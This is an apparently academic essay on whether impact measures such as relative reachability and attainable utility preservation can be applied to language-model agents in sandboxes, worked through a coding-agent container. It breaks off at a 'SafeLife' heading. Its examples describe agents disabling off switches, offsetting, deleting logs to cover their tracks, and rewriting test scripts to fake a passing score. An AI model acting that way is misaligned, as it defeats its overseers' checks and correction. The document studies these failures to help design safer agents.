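# Formal safety definitions in software and text environments that have no written transition model

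## What formal safety definitions assume and what an agent sandbox provides

AI safety researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of several behaviours they want agents to avoid. An impact measure penalises an agent for how far its actions change the world relative to a baseline, such as the world in which it had done nothing. Researchers use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities, to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent has reason to influence. Other definitions specify when an agent has tampered with its own reward, and when an action has left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Researchers mostly tested these definitions in small artificial worlds, often grids of squares, where they had written every rule of movement themselves.

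Many agents now act in environments that have no written transition model. A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model and carries out the commands or tool calls that come back. It usually works in a sandbox, a contained software or text environment where its mistakes do limited damage. For example, the sandbox might be a Linux machine with a code repository, a database and a mail account, and nobody has written down how such a machine moves from one state to the next in a form one could calculate with. Whether a safety definition can still be applied there depends on whether the sandbox can supply the quantities the definition uses.

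### The Markov decision process

Most of the definitions start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. A state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. The transition function, or transition model, T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor.

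A two-state example is enough to show how the parts work. Suppose a program's test is either failing or passing, and at each step the agent can edit the program or wait.

| State now | Action | Probability of failing next | Probability of passing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Edit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failing | Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Passing | Edit | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Passing | Wait | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the reward is 1 for every step that ends with the test passing, and γ is 0.9. Under the policy "edit while failing, wait while passing", the passing state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. For the failing state, V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 9.1. If an edit succeeded only one time in ten, V would be about 5.3. The table can also be used to calculate probabilities that don't depend on reward. For example, an agent that follows this policy from the failing state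 has a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, of reaching the passing state within three steps. Several safety definitions require reachability probabilities like this one, and therefore require the table.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, such as the text that a command prints. It has to act on the history of its observations, because a single observation may fit many states.

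### Three kinds of access to an environment

The calculation above used an explicit model, in which the transition probabilities are written down and can be used in calculations without running anything. With such a model, one can compute exact averages over what happens next, list every state that an action makes unreachable, and find the probability of an event too rare to appear in testing.

A resettable simulator provides less information than a written transition model. One can return it to a saved state and run it again, but one can't see its rules. To estimate the probability of passing within three steps, one could run the policy 100 times from the same saved state and count the passes. If the true probability is 0.875, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.03, and more runs will shrink the error. Rare events are harder to assess this way. If an event never happens in 100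 independent runs, its probability could still be as high as 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A quantity that depends on all states, including those no run has visited, is harder still to estimate.

A single live run cannot be reset or copied, so it shows what followed the action the agent took. One can only infer what would have followed another action from the same state, using other runs that seem similar or assumptions about the environment.

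Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, make much the same distinctions under other names. Moerland and colleagues distinguish access that shows the full distribution of next states from access that shows one sample, and environments that can be set to any state from those that only move forward. They match each kind of access to an algorithm. Value iteration computes values for all states from the full probabilities, Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly samples possible futures from a chosen state, and Q-learning needs only the stream of experience. They note that more informative access is harder to obtain. They use "resettable" to mean able to return to the start of an episode, whereas here it means able to return to any saved state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a closer term, the local simulator, which can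 return to any state that the run has already visited. Many simulators allow this without much work because, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes, saving checkpoints of the simulator's state is enough.

*AI Planning* (2024) also describes a level above the explicit model, called structured access, in which the probabilities are known and come with a representation of their internal structure that an algorithm can exploit. Causal influence diagrams require something like this because they need named variables and arrows between them in addition to a table of whole states.

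Access also limits which kinds of questions one can answer. People who carry umbrellas arrive at work wetter than people who don't, because they carry them when it rains, so seeing an umbrella supports a prediction of wet clothes. Giving everyone an umbrella each morning is an intervention, and it would leave people drier on average. If Ana left her umbrella at home on Tuesday and got soaked, whether she would have stayed dry with it is a counterfactual question. The answer depends on Tuesday's wind, which an average over many days doesn't contain. One can answer prediction and intervention questions exactly with an explicit model and approximately with a resettable simulator. Neither kind of access necessarily settles the counterfactual question, because a second run may draw new chance events, and the averages from any number of experiments can be consistent with several different answers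 about a single case.

### Kinds of sandbox

The sandboxes in which researchers test language-model agents differ in where the state sits and in whether anyone has written the rules.

Coding agents mostly work in containers, isolated sets of files and processes on a shared machine. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, uses Docker, a widely used container system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an instruction in plain language, a container, a test suite that checks the result and a worked solution. Starting a fresh container restores the beginning of the task, but returning to a point partway through is harder. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), Docker cannot clone a running container, and stopping it, saving its files and relaunching it loses whatever the programs held in memory. The paper's system clones processes,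 files and memory together. Virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, can do something similar. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports saving the screen, memory and disk of a desktop machine before each candidate action and restoring them afterwards. The comparison between actions was deterministic on most tasks, and the exceptions occurred where the screen showed internet content such as search results.

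In office and customer-service sandboxes, the agent calls tools backed by a database or a set of simulated apps. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a shop and an airline this way in *τ-bench*. The state is the contents of the database, and each tool is a deterministic Python function that maps one state to the next. A language model plays the customer, however, so the same message from the agent can get different replies. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches a goal state. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) notes that restoring a tool environment may take a database snapshot, a filesystem image or some other mechanism, depending on the underlying system.

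The shop's database changes only when the agent calls a tool. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most agent benchmarks for the same limitation. Its simulated smartphone has twelve apps and 101 tools, and its clock runs while the model composes an answer, so a message can arrive before the answer is finished. Replay is still possible if the designers fix the outside events beforehand. *LiveGeo* (2026) does this for a changing geographic world. The agent decides when to look again, but its actions cannot alter the content or order of the scheduled changes.

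Web replicas are working copies of websites. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system from open-source software, filled them with data sampled from real sites, and supplied scripts that reset them to a fixed initial state. The agent's actions include "noop", which does nothing. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) instead starts from finite state machines, which are formal descriptions of the states a system can be in and the moves between them, and generates websites from those.

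Researchers have written transition rules for some text games but not for others. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, generate games from a logic engine, so the full state has a known structure and the transitions are deterministic. *ALFWorld* (2020), which uses the same engine, prints one of the rules, in which opening a microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open". Researchers have no such rules for commercial games such as *Zork*. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, therefore save the game, try a command, check whether the game's internal tree of objects has changed, and restore the save before trying the next command. The check occasionally misses an effect because some changes appear only in global variables outside the tree. So even a sandbox that restores perfectly may give an incomplete view of what an action did.

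Last, a language model can simulate the whole environment. In *OccuBench* (2026), the agent issues a tool call and a model writes the response, guided by a prompt with the simulation rules, a list of tools and a description of the initial state. The current state exists only implicitly, in the conversation in the simulating model's context, and no database stores it.

### The transition function in sandbox papers

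Papers on sandboxes usually open with the same formalism as the safety definitions, but this doesn't by itself mean that the definitions carry over. In *BeSafe-Bench*, a benchmark of agent safety on the web, on mobile phones and in simulated robotics, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process with a transition function T from states and actions to states. They say that T is "deterministically instantiated by the underlying environment dynamics", which may differ between environments. They then describe the observations and actions but give no rule for T.

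The omission is common, and in each of the following papers T stands for whatever the machine does next. Zhou and colleagues write that T is "defined by the underlying implementation of each website". *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks, says it is "governed by the underlying software and OS logic". *OSWorld* (2024), which provides the desktop infrastructure *OS-MAP* builds on, states only that T takes a state and an action and returns a state. *AgentStudio* (2024), a toolkit for agents on real devices, says T reflects "the real-time dynamics of computer environments".

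A benchmark doesn't need a written transition model. Li and colleagues start every assessment from a fresh snapshot, let the agent act, and then apply fixed checks and a language-model judge to the record. They tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks, and the best completed 35 per cent of its tasks without a safety violation. This required only one next state per step, which the software produced by running. They also counted a risk only when an executed action had an observable effect on the environment. A definition that depends on what the agent could still have reached, or what it had an incentive to do, requires more than the states that occurred.

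It is fair to object that the software's source code is itself a written transition rule. In a small case I would accept the objection—

the tools that Yao and colleagues wrote are Python functions that one can read and reason about—but it does not stretch to a Linux machine. The kernel, the libraries and the programs together fix what a command will do, yet in practice the way to find out is to run it. The code also leaves out part of what determines the next state. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, who study language models as stand-ins for tool environments, write the transition as T(s, a; ξ), where ξ stands for runtime inputs such as clock values. Their transition is deterministic only once ξ is fixed. On a machine with a clock and a network connection, then, "deterministic" is a claim about a state description that includes the time and everything the network will deliver.

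### The coding agent

One example illustrates all the definitions. A language-model agent in a Linux container must make a failing test pass. The container holds a repository with a small billing program whose rounding test fails. It also holds a test script that runs the tests and writes the agent's score, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. There is also a ticket database, where the program's users have reported faults, and a report that summarises the state of the code and the open tickets. The agent can read and change all of this with ordinary commands, and it has a mail tool.

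The agent can get a score of 1 by correcting the rounding, deleting the failing test, or rewriting the test script so that it always writes 1. Along the way, it might delete tickets to free disk space or email a customer to ask which rounding rule applies.

Some things change whether or not the agent acts. The clock advances, background processes write to their logs, and a scheduled job rewrites the report from the repository and the tickets at two o'clock each night. A different report in the morning therefore doesn't prove that the agent changed it, though the agent may have affected it indirectly by editing files that the job reads.

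The people who receive mail, their replies, and the designers with their idea of a good repair are all outside the container. *Planarian* (2026) draws a similar boundary for agents in general, between local machine state, such as files and running processes, and the state of external network services. A suitable snapshot makes the inside of the container a resettable simulator, but events outside it happen in a single live run. If a customer has already read a message, restoring the container only removes the agent's record of having sent it.

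### Four verdicts

Each definition gets one of four verdicts for this container: exact, estimate, substitute or inapplicable. The verdict depends on both the definition and the environment, so the same definition can be exact in a text game and only an estimate in a container.

It is **exact** if one can compute the defined quantity. For example, one can tell from the written rules of *ALFWorld*, without any runs, whether the agent can get from a closed microwave to an open one.

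An **estimate** approximates the defined quantity with a stated error. Suppose the repaired rounding test sometimes fails because it depends on timing. If we restore the container to the same saved state 100 times, run the test after each restore, and see it pass 93 times, the estimated probability of passing is 0.93, with a standard error of about 0.03. This assumes that the saved state does not also determine the timing.

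A **substitute** is a different quantity measured in place of the defined one. For example, a definition might use the number of future states the agent has made unreachable, while an engineer counts changed files instead. The count comes from a state diff, a list of what the agent's run added, modified or deleted. *Davinci-Tool* describes removing timestamps and other volatile fields so that such comparisons stay consistent between runs. Even with those fields removed, the count doesn't measure reachability, because deleting a temporary file counts the same as deleting the only copy of the ticket history.

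A definition is **inapplicable** if one of its terms refers to nothing in the environment. For example, a rule that compares the stored contents of a disk before and after an action is inapplicable in a world like that of *OccuBench*, which has no disk. One can ask the narrating model to describe the disk's contents before and after the action and compare the descriptions, but that would count as a substitute because it measures the model's text.

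## Relative reachability: penalising states put out of reach

Relative reachability is an impact measure that penalises an agent for states it could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. It is meant to penalise deleting the only copy of the ticket history more than deleting a temporary file that the agent can create again, a distinction that a count of changed files misses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed the measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* so that designers would not have to list every kind of damage in advance.

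### The penalty term by term

At each step the agent receives its task reward minus a weighted penalty:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets how much that deviation counts against the task. An agent can still do something irreversible when the task reward outweighs the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

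To define d, they first define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps that π takes to reach y from x, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can reach y with certainty in three steps and γᵣ is 0.9, then R is 0.729. If no policy ever reaches y, R is 0. If γᵣ is 1, R is the highest probability with which any policy eventually reaches y, however long it takes.

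Relative reachability compares these numbers for every state in the state space S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all y in S

Each term is the reachability that y has lost relative to the baseline. The "max" truncates the comparison to losses, so new possibilities neither add to the penalty nor offset old ones the agent has destroyed. This was a drawback in a gridworld where the agent could disable its own off switch. Disabling the switch opened up more states, which a truncated penalty ignores, and with a do-nothing baseline the truncated versions of the measure led the agent to disable it. Versions that penalised gains as well as losses did not lead it to do so.

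The penalty sums over all states so that it depends on the size of the damage. A simpler penalty, 1 − R(s; s′), measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so it reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that the agent must push out of its way. Every push is irreversible, but pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it sideways. Agents with the simpler penalty pushed it into the corner under every baseline, while agents with relative reachability pushed it sideways.

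### A world of four states

Suppose the container's state consists only of whether a cache is present and whether the report is fresh. At the start, the cache is present and the report is fresh. The agent can always make the report stale or fresh again. It can also delete the cache, but nobody can rebuild it. We set γᵣ to 1.

| State | Reachability if the agent does nothing | Reachability after it deletes the cache | Loss |
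|---|---|---|---|
| Cache present, report fresh | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cache present, report stale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cache absent, report fresh | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cache absent, report stale | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The deletion puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. If the agent could rebuild the cache, the penalty would be 0. If it can't and γᵣ is 0.9, the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4, or 0.475, because the stale report was one step away to begin with. Krakovna and colleagues get the same formula, (1 + γᵣ)/4, for an agent that breaks one of two vases.

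If a disk holds several files that nobody can replace and the agent deletes k of them, the share of states it puts out of reach is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. That is 0.5 for one file, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The penalty therefore rises with the number of files deleted, but hardly at all after the tenth. It is also 0.5 for any single file, whether that file is a forgotten cache or the ticket history. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value some states much more than others.

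### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent changes the environment. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end, a customer eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach, and a penalty measured from the starting state penalises the agent for this. Agents with that penalty took the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

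The nightly job does the same thing in the container. If it overwrites the old report and no copy exists, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains that report. If the penalty is measured against the starting state, the agent can lower it by disabling the job.

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and in the experiments it didn't. The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to its destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Agents with the discounted penalty collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt. A coding agent could similarly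 repair the rounding, wait for its score, and then restore the bug. The undiscounted, truncated penalty avoids this case because it doesn't penalise reversible changes, so the agent has nothing to offset.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would result if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing. It penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, which removes the incentive to offset. But on its own it misses delayed effects. Suppose that at eleven in the evening the agent corrupts a file that the nightly job reads. The report is not yet affected, and by two o'clock the corrupted file is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare reachability along the two simulated futures, giving later steps less weight. They call these simulations inaction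 rollouts. The "stepwise relative reachability" in their title combines this baseline, the rollouts and the sum over states.

It performed well in the sushi, vase and box worlds, but the conditions were favourable. The agents learned over 10,000 episodes, and a perfect model of the environment supplied the outcome of doing nothing. The researchers also tuned β separately for each penalty and each world, using a performance score that reflected the designers' real preferences and was hidden from the agent. The results show that a suitable β existed in these grids, but not how to find one without such a score. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that a designer who lowers the penalty's weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage.

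### Future tasks

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Each future task is to reach some goal state, and in their experiments every state was equally likely to be the goal. To prevent interference, they compare the agent with an imaginary second agent that starts the future task from the inaction baseline. The agent gets the reward only once both have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. If the agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the task contributes the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. In deterministic environments, this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that no policy earns more of it than the baseline policy. The proof does not cover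 environments with chance events.

The 2020 paper also recommends against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a coding agent that moves a configuration file to run its tests gains nothing by putting it back before the nightly job that needs it. Lindner and colleagues consider neither baseline satisfactory, because the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to close the door and the other can restore the incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

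### Doing nothing while the nightly job runs

All versions except the starting-state one need a no-op. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues assumed the agent had a special no-op action with the same effect as switching it off for one step. Their 2020 paper took the baseline policy as given and left how to choose it out of scope.

Every step in a gridworld takes the same amount of time, but commands in a container don't. Suppose a nightly job replaces a report at two o'clock, and the agent starts a five-minute test suite at 1:58. If the no-op returns at once, the baseline state still contains yesterday's report while the actual state contains today's, so the agent would be penalised for what the nightly job did. The no-op therefore has to last five minutes, so that the job runs in both the baseline and the actual environment.

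"Doing nothing" can still mean several things. An agent that waits keeps its processes alive, and one of them may hold a lock on a file that the job needs. Switching the agent off releases the lock. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compares with a world in which the AI was never turned on, where the lock never existed. These three versions can produce three different reports, and the formula gives no reason to choose one over the others. A designer can choose by stipulation, as in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions in which a contract specifies both the no-op and the parts of the external state that count.

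After choosing a no-op, one can try to observe its result by running it in a copy of the container. The sum over states is the harder part of relative reachability.

### What counts as state

In this example, a log can hold from zero to nine lines and currently holds four. Every command adds a line, and the agent cannot remove any. If the agent does nothing, lengths four to nine remain reachable. After any command, only lengths five to nine are reachable. One of the ten possible lengths has been put out of reach, so the penalty is 0.1. Listing a directory and deleting the ticket history both receive this penalty because the state records only the log.

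Adding more facts to the state helps at first. Combining the log with the cache and the report gives 40 states. If one command can change any of these facts but a full log blocks further commands, doing nothing leaves 21 states reachable. A harmless command leaves 17, for a penalty of 4/40, or 0.1. Deleting the cache leaves 9, for a penalty of 12/40, or 0.3, so the measure still penalises the deletion more than the harmless command.

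The penalty stops distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones once the log records the time and text of each command, as real logs often do. Suppose the agent runs a command at 14:05 and cannot edit the log. Every state it can reach from then on contains the 14:05 entry, and no state reachable from the baseline does, so the two sets don't overlap. R(s; y) is therefore zero for every state y reachable from the baseline, and the penalty becomes (1/|S|) · Σ R(s′; y), which doesn't depend on the action. The agent receives the same penalty for listing a directory as for erasing the database, and changing β raises or lowers both equally. It can reduce the total only by issuing fewer commands, for example by combining several into one line.

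If the agent can edit the log, the flat penalty disappears from the undiscounted measure, because the agent could always restore the old log. With discounting and the inaction baseline, however, restoring the old log lowers the penalty, so the agent has a reason to delete the record of what it did. This literally fits Lindner and colleagues' description of offsetting, in which an agent "covers up its tracks".

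Writable files cause the opposite error. If the state is the contents of the disk without the log, R takes the maximum over all policies, including one that retypes the deleted ticket history word for word. Perhaps no agent knows those words, but R depends only on whether the policy exists. The undiscounted penalty for deleting the only copy is therefore zero. With discounting, the penalty depends on how many commands the retyping would take, so deleting a long file of no value can incur a larger penalty than deleting a short one with a customer's address. This problem could not arise in the gridworlds, where no sequence of moves creates a vase. The four-state example assumed that "nobody can rebuild it", but that assumption doesn't follow from a full description of the disk.

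So a complete description of the machine gives the wrong answer in both directions, and somebody has to decide which details count. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, makes the same point about the physical world. Any action changes an enormous number of atoms, but most of those changes don't matter, so a useful definition of impact depends on which changes people care about. Practical schemes already make such choices. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies reading a file or querying a database as leaving the world unchanged, which is true only if the world excludes access times and query logs.

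### Whether anyone can decide reachability

The agent can write and run any program, so verifying its safety may be impossible in general. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a policy that repeatedly reads its context, asks a computer to run a program and adds the output to the context. They call the agent unsafe on an input if it ever requests a program from a dangerous class. Whether a program belongs to the class depends only on what it computes, not on how its code is written. Their proof uses an agent that runs some program p and, if p halts, requests a dangerous program. This agent is unsafe exactly when p halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program halts.

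The theorem is about what one fixed agent will request, whereas reachability depends on whether any policy could get the environment into a given state. This is sometimes easy to decide. If the state only requires a file that the agent may write, it is reachable. The halting problem still applies where the agent has no such shortcut. For example, a service that the agent can neither inspect nor influence might unlock an archive when its calculation ends. The state with the unlocked archive is then reachable if and only if the calculation halts, so if memory is unlimited, no general method can compute R for every service of this kind.

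Franco and Gershenson treat the limited memory of real machines as a separate case. They limit the number of entries in the context, the size of each entry and the running time of each tool call, and they require that an algorithm can decide what belongs to the dangerous class. Safety is then decidable, because one can run the agent until it stops, makes a dangerous request or returns to an earlier context. Lifting any one of the three limits makes safety undecidable again. Even with all three, deciding safety is PSPACE-complete for agents and tools that run in polynomial time. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, which have no known fast general method. A verifier that can only query the agent, not read its code, needs at least (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 queries in the worst case, where L is the number of entries and B is the largest value of an entry.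 That is 1,002 queries for three one-digit entries and about 10²⁴⁰⁸ for a thousand one-byte entries.

A closed container has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle every question about reachability, but one gigabyte of disk already allows 2 to the power of eight billion different contents. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the exact relative reachability measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, because it compares all pairs of states. In 2020 the exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. I think the size of the state space is a much bigger obstacle here than undecidability.

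Sampling doesn't solve this. Repeated runs estimate one policy's chance of reaching a state, which is only a lower bound on R because a better policy may exist. The penalty subtracts one such estimate from another, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. The 2020 experiments did use a small neural network to approximate the values of sampled goals. On the three-box puzzle, it reduced the average number of side effects per episode from 3 to about 1. That is useful, but it took 100,000 episodes of training in a tiny world, and the size of the error in a container is unknown.

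### Abstract states

Arguably, the penalty doesn't require the full state. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing a world by a large set of chosen variables and treating worlds as equivalent when those variables have the same values. For the coding agent, four yes-or-no facts might be enough: whether the tests pass, whether the ticket history is complete, whether the report is current and whether the cache is present. These give 16 states, and an engineer can write down which operations change which facts and compute the penalty as in the table above. Adding log lines carries no penalty, and deleting the ticket history carries a penalty of 0.5.

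The reply works, but it assumes that somebody already knows what matters. Krakovna and colleagues hoped to avoid "defining disruptions in terms of predefined state features", and the four facts are such features. The agent is not penalised for damage that leaves all four unchanged. If "complete" means that every ticket still has its row in the database, the agent can erase the comments on every ticket without penalty.

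It also assumes that states with the same description allow the same moves. Suppose the agent can rebuild the cache from a package server, but only while that server is running. The description "cache absent" doesn't record whether the server is running, so the reachability of "cache present" has no single value. The penalty for deleting the cache is 0 if the server is running and 0.5 if it has closed. The engineer can add the server as a fifth fact, but the server has dependencies too. Lindner and colleagues add that small disturbances can still show up in coarse features, and that a more capable agent might do better by changing its own features, in which case the designer would no longer control how coarse they are.

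For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues offer a softer version that gives the agent partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state similar to y, where δ is the distance between the two states. A distance that ignores log lines would remove the flat penalty, but whoever chooses δ must then judge which differences matter. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, objects to using states at all. Attainable utility preservation instead measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals.

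Recent work on language-model agents mostly judges whether individual tool calls can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent. In its method, people record whether each tool's effects can be undone, and a program uses these records to classify calls without consulting a model. Writing and reviewing the records still takes judgement. *POLAR* (2026) starts from a definition in classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. It derives a graded score from typed relations between the things a tool affects. Both approaches assess a call before it runs, which is valuable for the mail tool because restoring a snapshot cannot undo its effects. Neither approach counts the states that a call puts out of reach.

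For the coding agent's container, the verdict is **substitute**. Relative reachability can be computed exactly in the four-state world, and could be in a text game with written rules and few enough states to enumerate. In the container, its value over the full state cannot be calculated, and sampling gives an estimate with no stated error. Even the true value would miss the loss of the ticket history because of the retyping problem. An engineer can instead compute a penalty over a few chosen facts, with assumptions about what the agent could restore.

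## Attainable utility preservation: penalising changes in the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact measure based on goals, whereas relative reachability is based on states. It penalises an agent when an action changes how well the agent could pursue goals other than its task. Deleting the ticket history, for example, makes it harder to look up old faults or answer a customer. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the measure in *Conservative Agency* for designers who expect to get the reward function wrong at first and correct it later. The agent should still be able to pursue the corrected reward, which nobody has written yet. Turner et al. expect that an agent that stays able to pursue many other goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one.

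### The penalty

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward under Rᵢ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and afterwards acts in the best possible way for Rᵢ. The penalty compares each Q-value with the one for the no-op, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over i = 1 to n

The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary rewards, which only measure what it could have done. The comparison starts afresh at each step, so the baseline is stepwise inaction.

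Suppose the coding agent is about to permanently delete the tickets to free disk space, and the designer has chosen two auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of the no-op | Q-value of deleting the tickets | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find past faults in the ticket history | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Build the billing program | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.6. On its own this number means little, because multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten without changing what the best policies do. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the sum of the no-op's Q-values, here 1.7. The designer can also use the penalty of some mild reference action. The agent then maximises

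R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Deleting the tickets costs 0.35λ.

Scaling also gives λ a reference point. In the gridworlds where Turner and colleagues tested the method, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. All auxiliary values then fell to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the net reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. A designer can start with λ above 1 and lower it until the agent does something useful, although Lindner and colleagues' warning that an agent can jump suddenly from inactivity to damage also applies.

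Relative reachability is a special case with one auxiliary reward for each state and a penalty only for losses. Choosing other rewards can avoid one of its problems in the container, because a new log line incurs no penalty if no auxiliary reward depends on the log. Random rewards over full machine states would bring the problem back, because two states that differ by one log line would have unrelated rewards.

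### Why gains count too

AUP takes the absolute difference, so it also penalises an agent for becoming better at the auxiliary goals, even though nobody minds if it gets better at pursuing the right objective. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is off can't pursue anything, so disabling the switch raises its Q-values above those of the no-op. In their tests, agents disabled the switch under a version of AUP that penalised only losses, as they did under the truncated form of relative reachability.

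Similarly, copying an administrator's password in the container would make nearly every goal easier and remove no options, so a loss-only penalty would be zero.

However, the formula doesn't distinguish a safeguard from an ordinary obstacle. If the agent repairs a broken package server, building the program becomes easier, and the penalty is as large as if the agent had made building harder by the same amount. A designer who wants such repairs has to leave the goal of building the program out of the auxiliary set or lower λ, and both changes weaken the protection against the stolen password.

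### Learning the values without a model

An agent can learn Q-values from experience alone. In Q-learning, it takes action a in state s, sees the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate a little way towards a target:

target = r + γ · (highest Q-value available in s′)

The update uses one observed next state and no transition probabilities. Once learned, the Q-function returns a value for the no-op in the current state, even though the agent did something else there. Computing the penalty therefore doesn't require a second copy of the environment, provided the agent has tried the no-op often enough in similar states.

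Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In the first four, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch or blocking a moving pallet. The fifth was the offsetting test with the vase on the belt. The agent learned Q-values for 30 random auxiliary rewards over 6,000 episodes, though five rewards were enough in the crate world. It avoided the side effect in every world except the one with the off switch, which it disabled.

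The failure comes from the definition of a Q-value, which assumes the best behaviour from the next step onward. In that world the agent had two steps to disable the switch. If it did nothing at the first step, the best policy for staying on would disable the switch at the second, so doing nothing had almost the same value for the auxiliary goal as disabling the switch at once. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step spent switched on and γ at 0.996, the two values are 249 and 250. The penalty is therefore 1, but it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with actual shutdown.

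To correct this, Turner and colleagues used a model to add inaction rollouts, as in relative reachability, and compared the auxiliary values at the end of the rollouts. Agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. So AUP can be learned without a model, but the version that handles delayed effects needs a model or at least a simulator.

The same thing happens in the container when the agent corrupts a file hours before the nightly job reads it. The auxiliary goal of a correct morning report barely loses value at first, because the best policy for that goal would repair the file at once. But the coding agent has no reason to follow that policy, and if it doesn't, the report comes out wrong and the agent has incurred almost no penalty for it.

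### SafeLife

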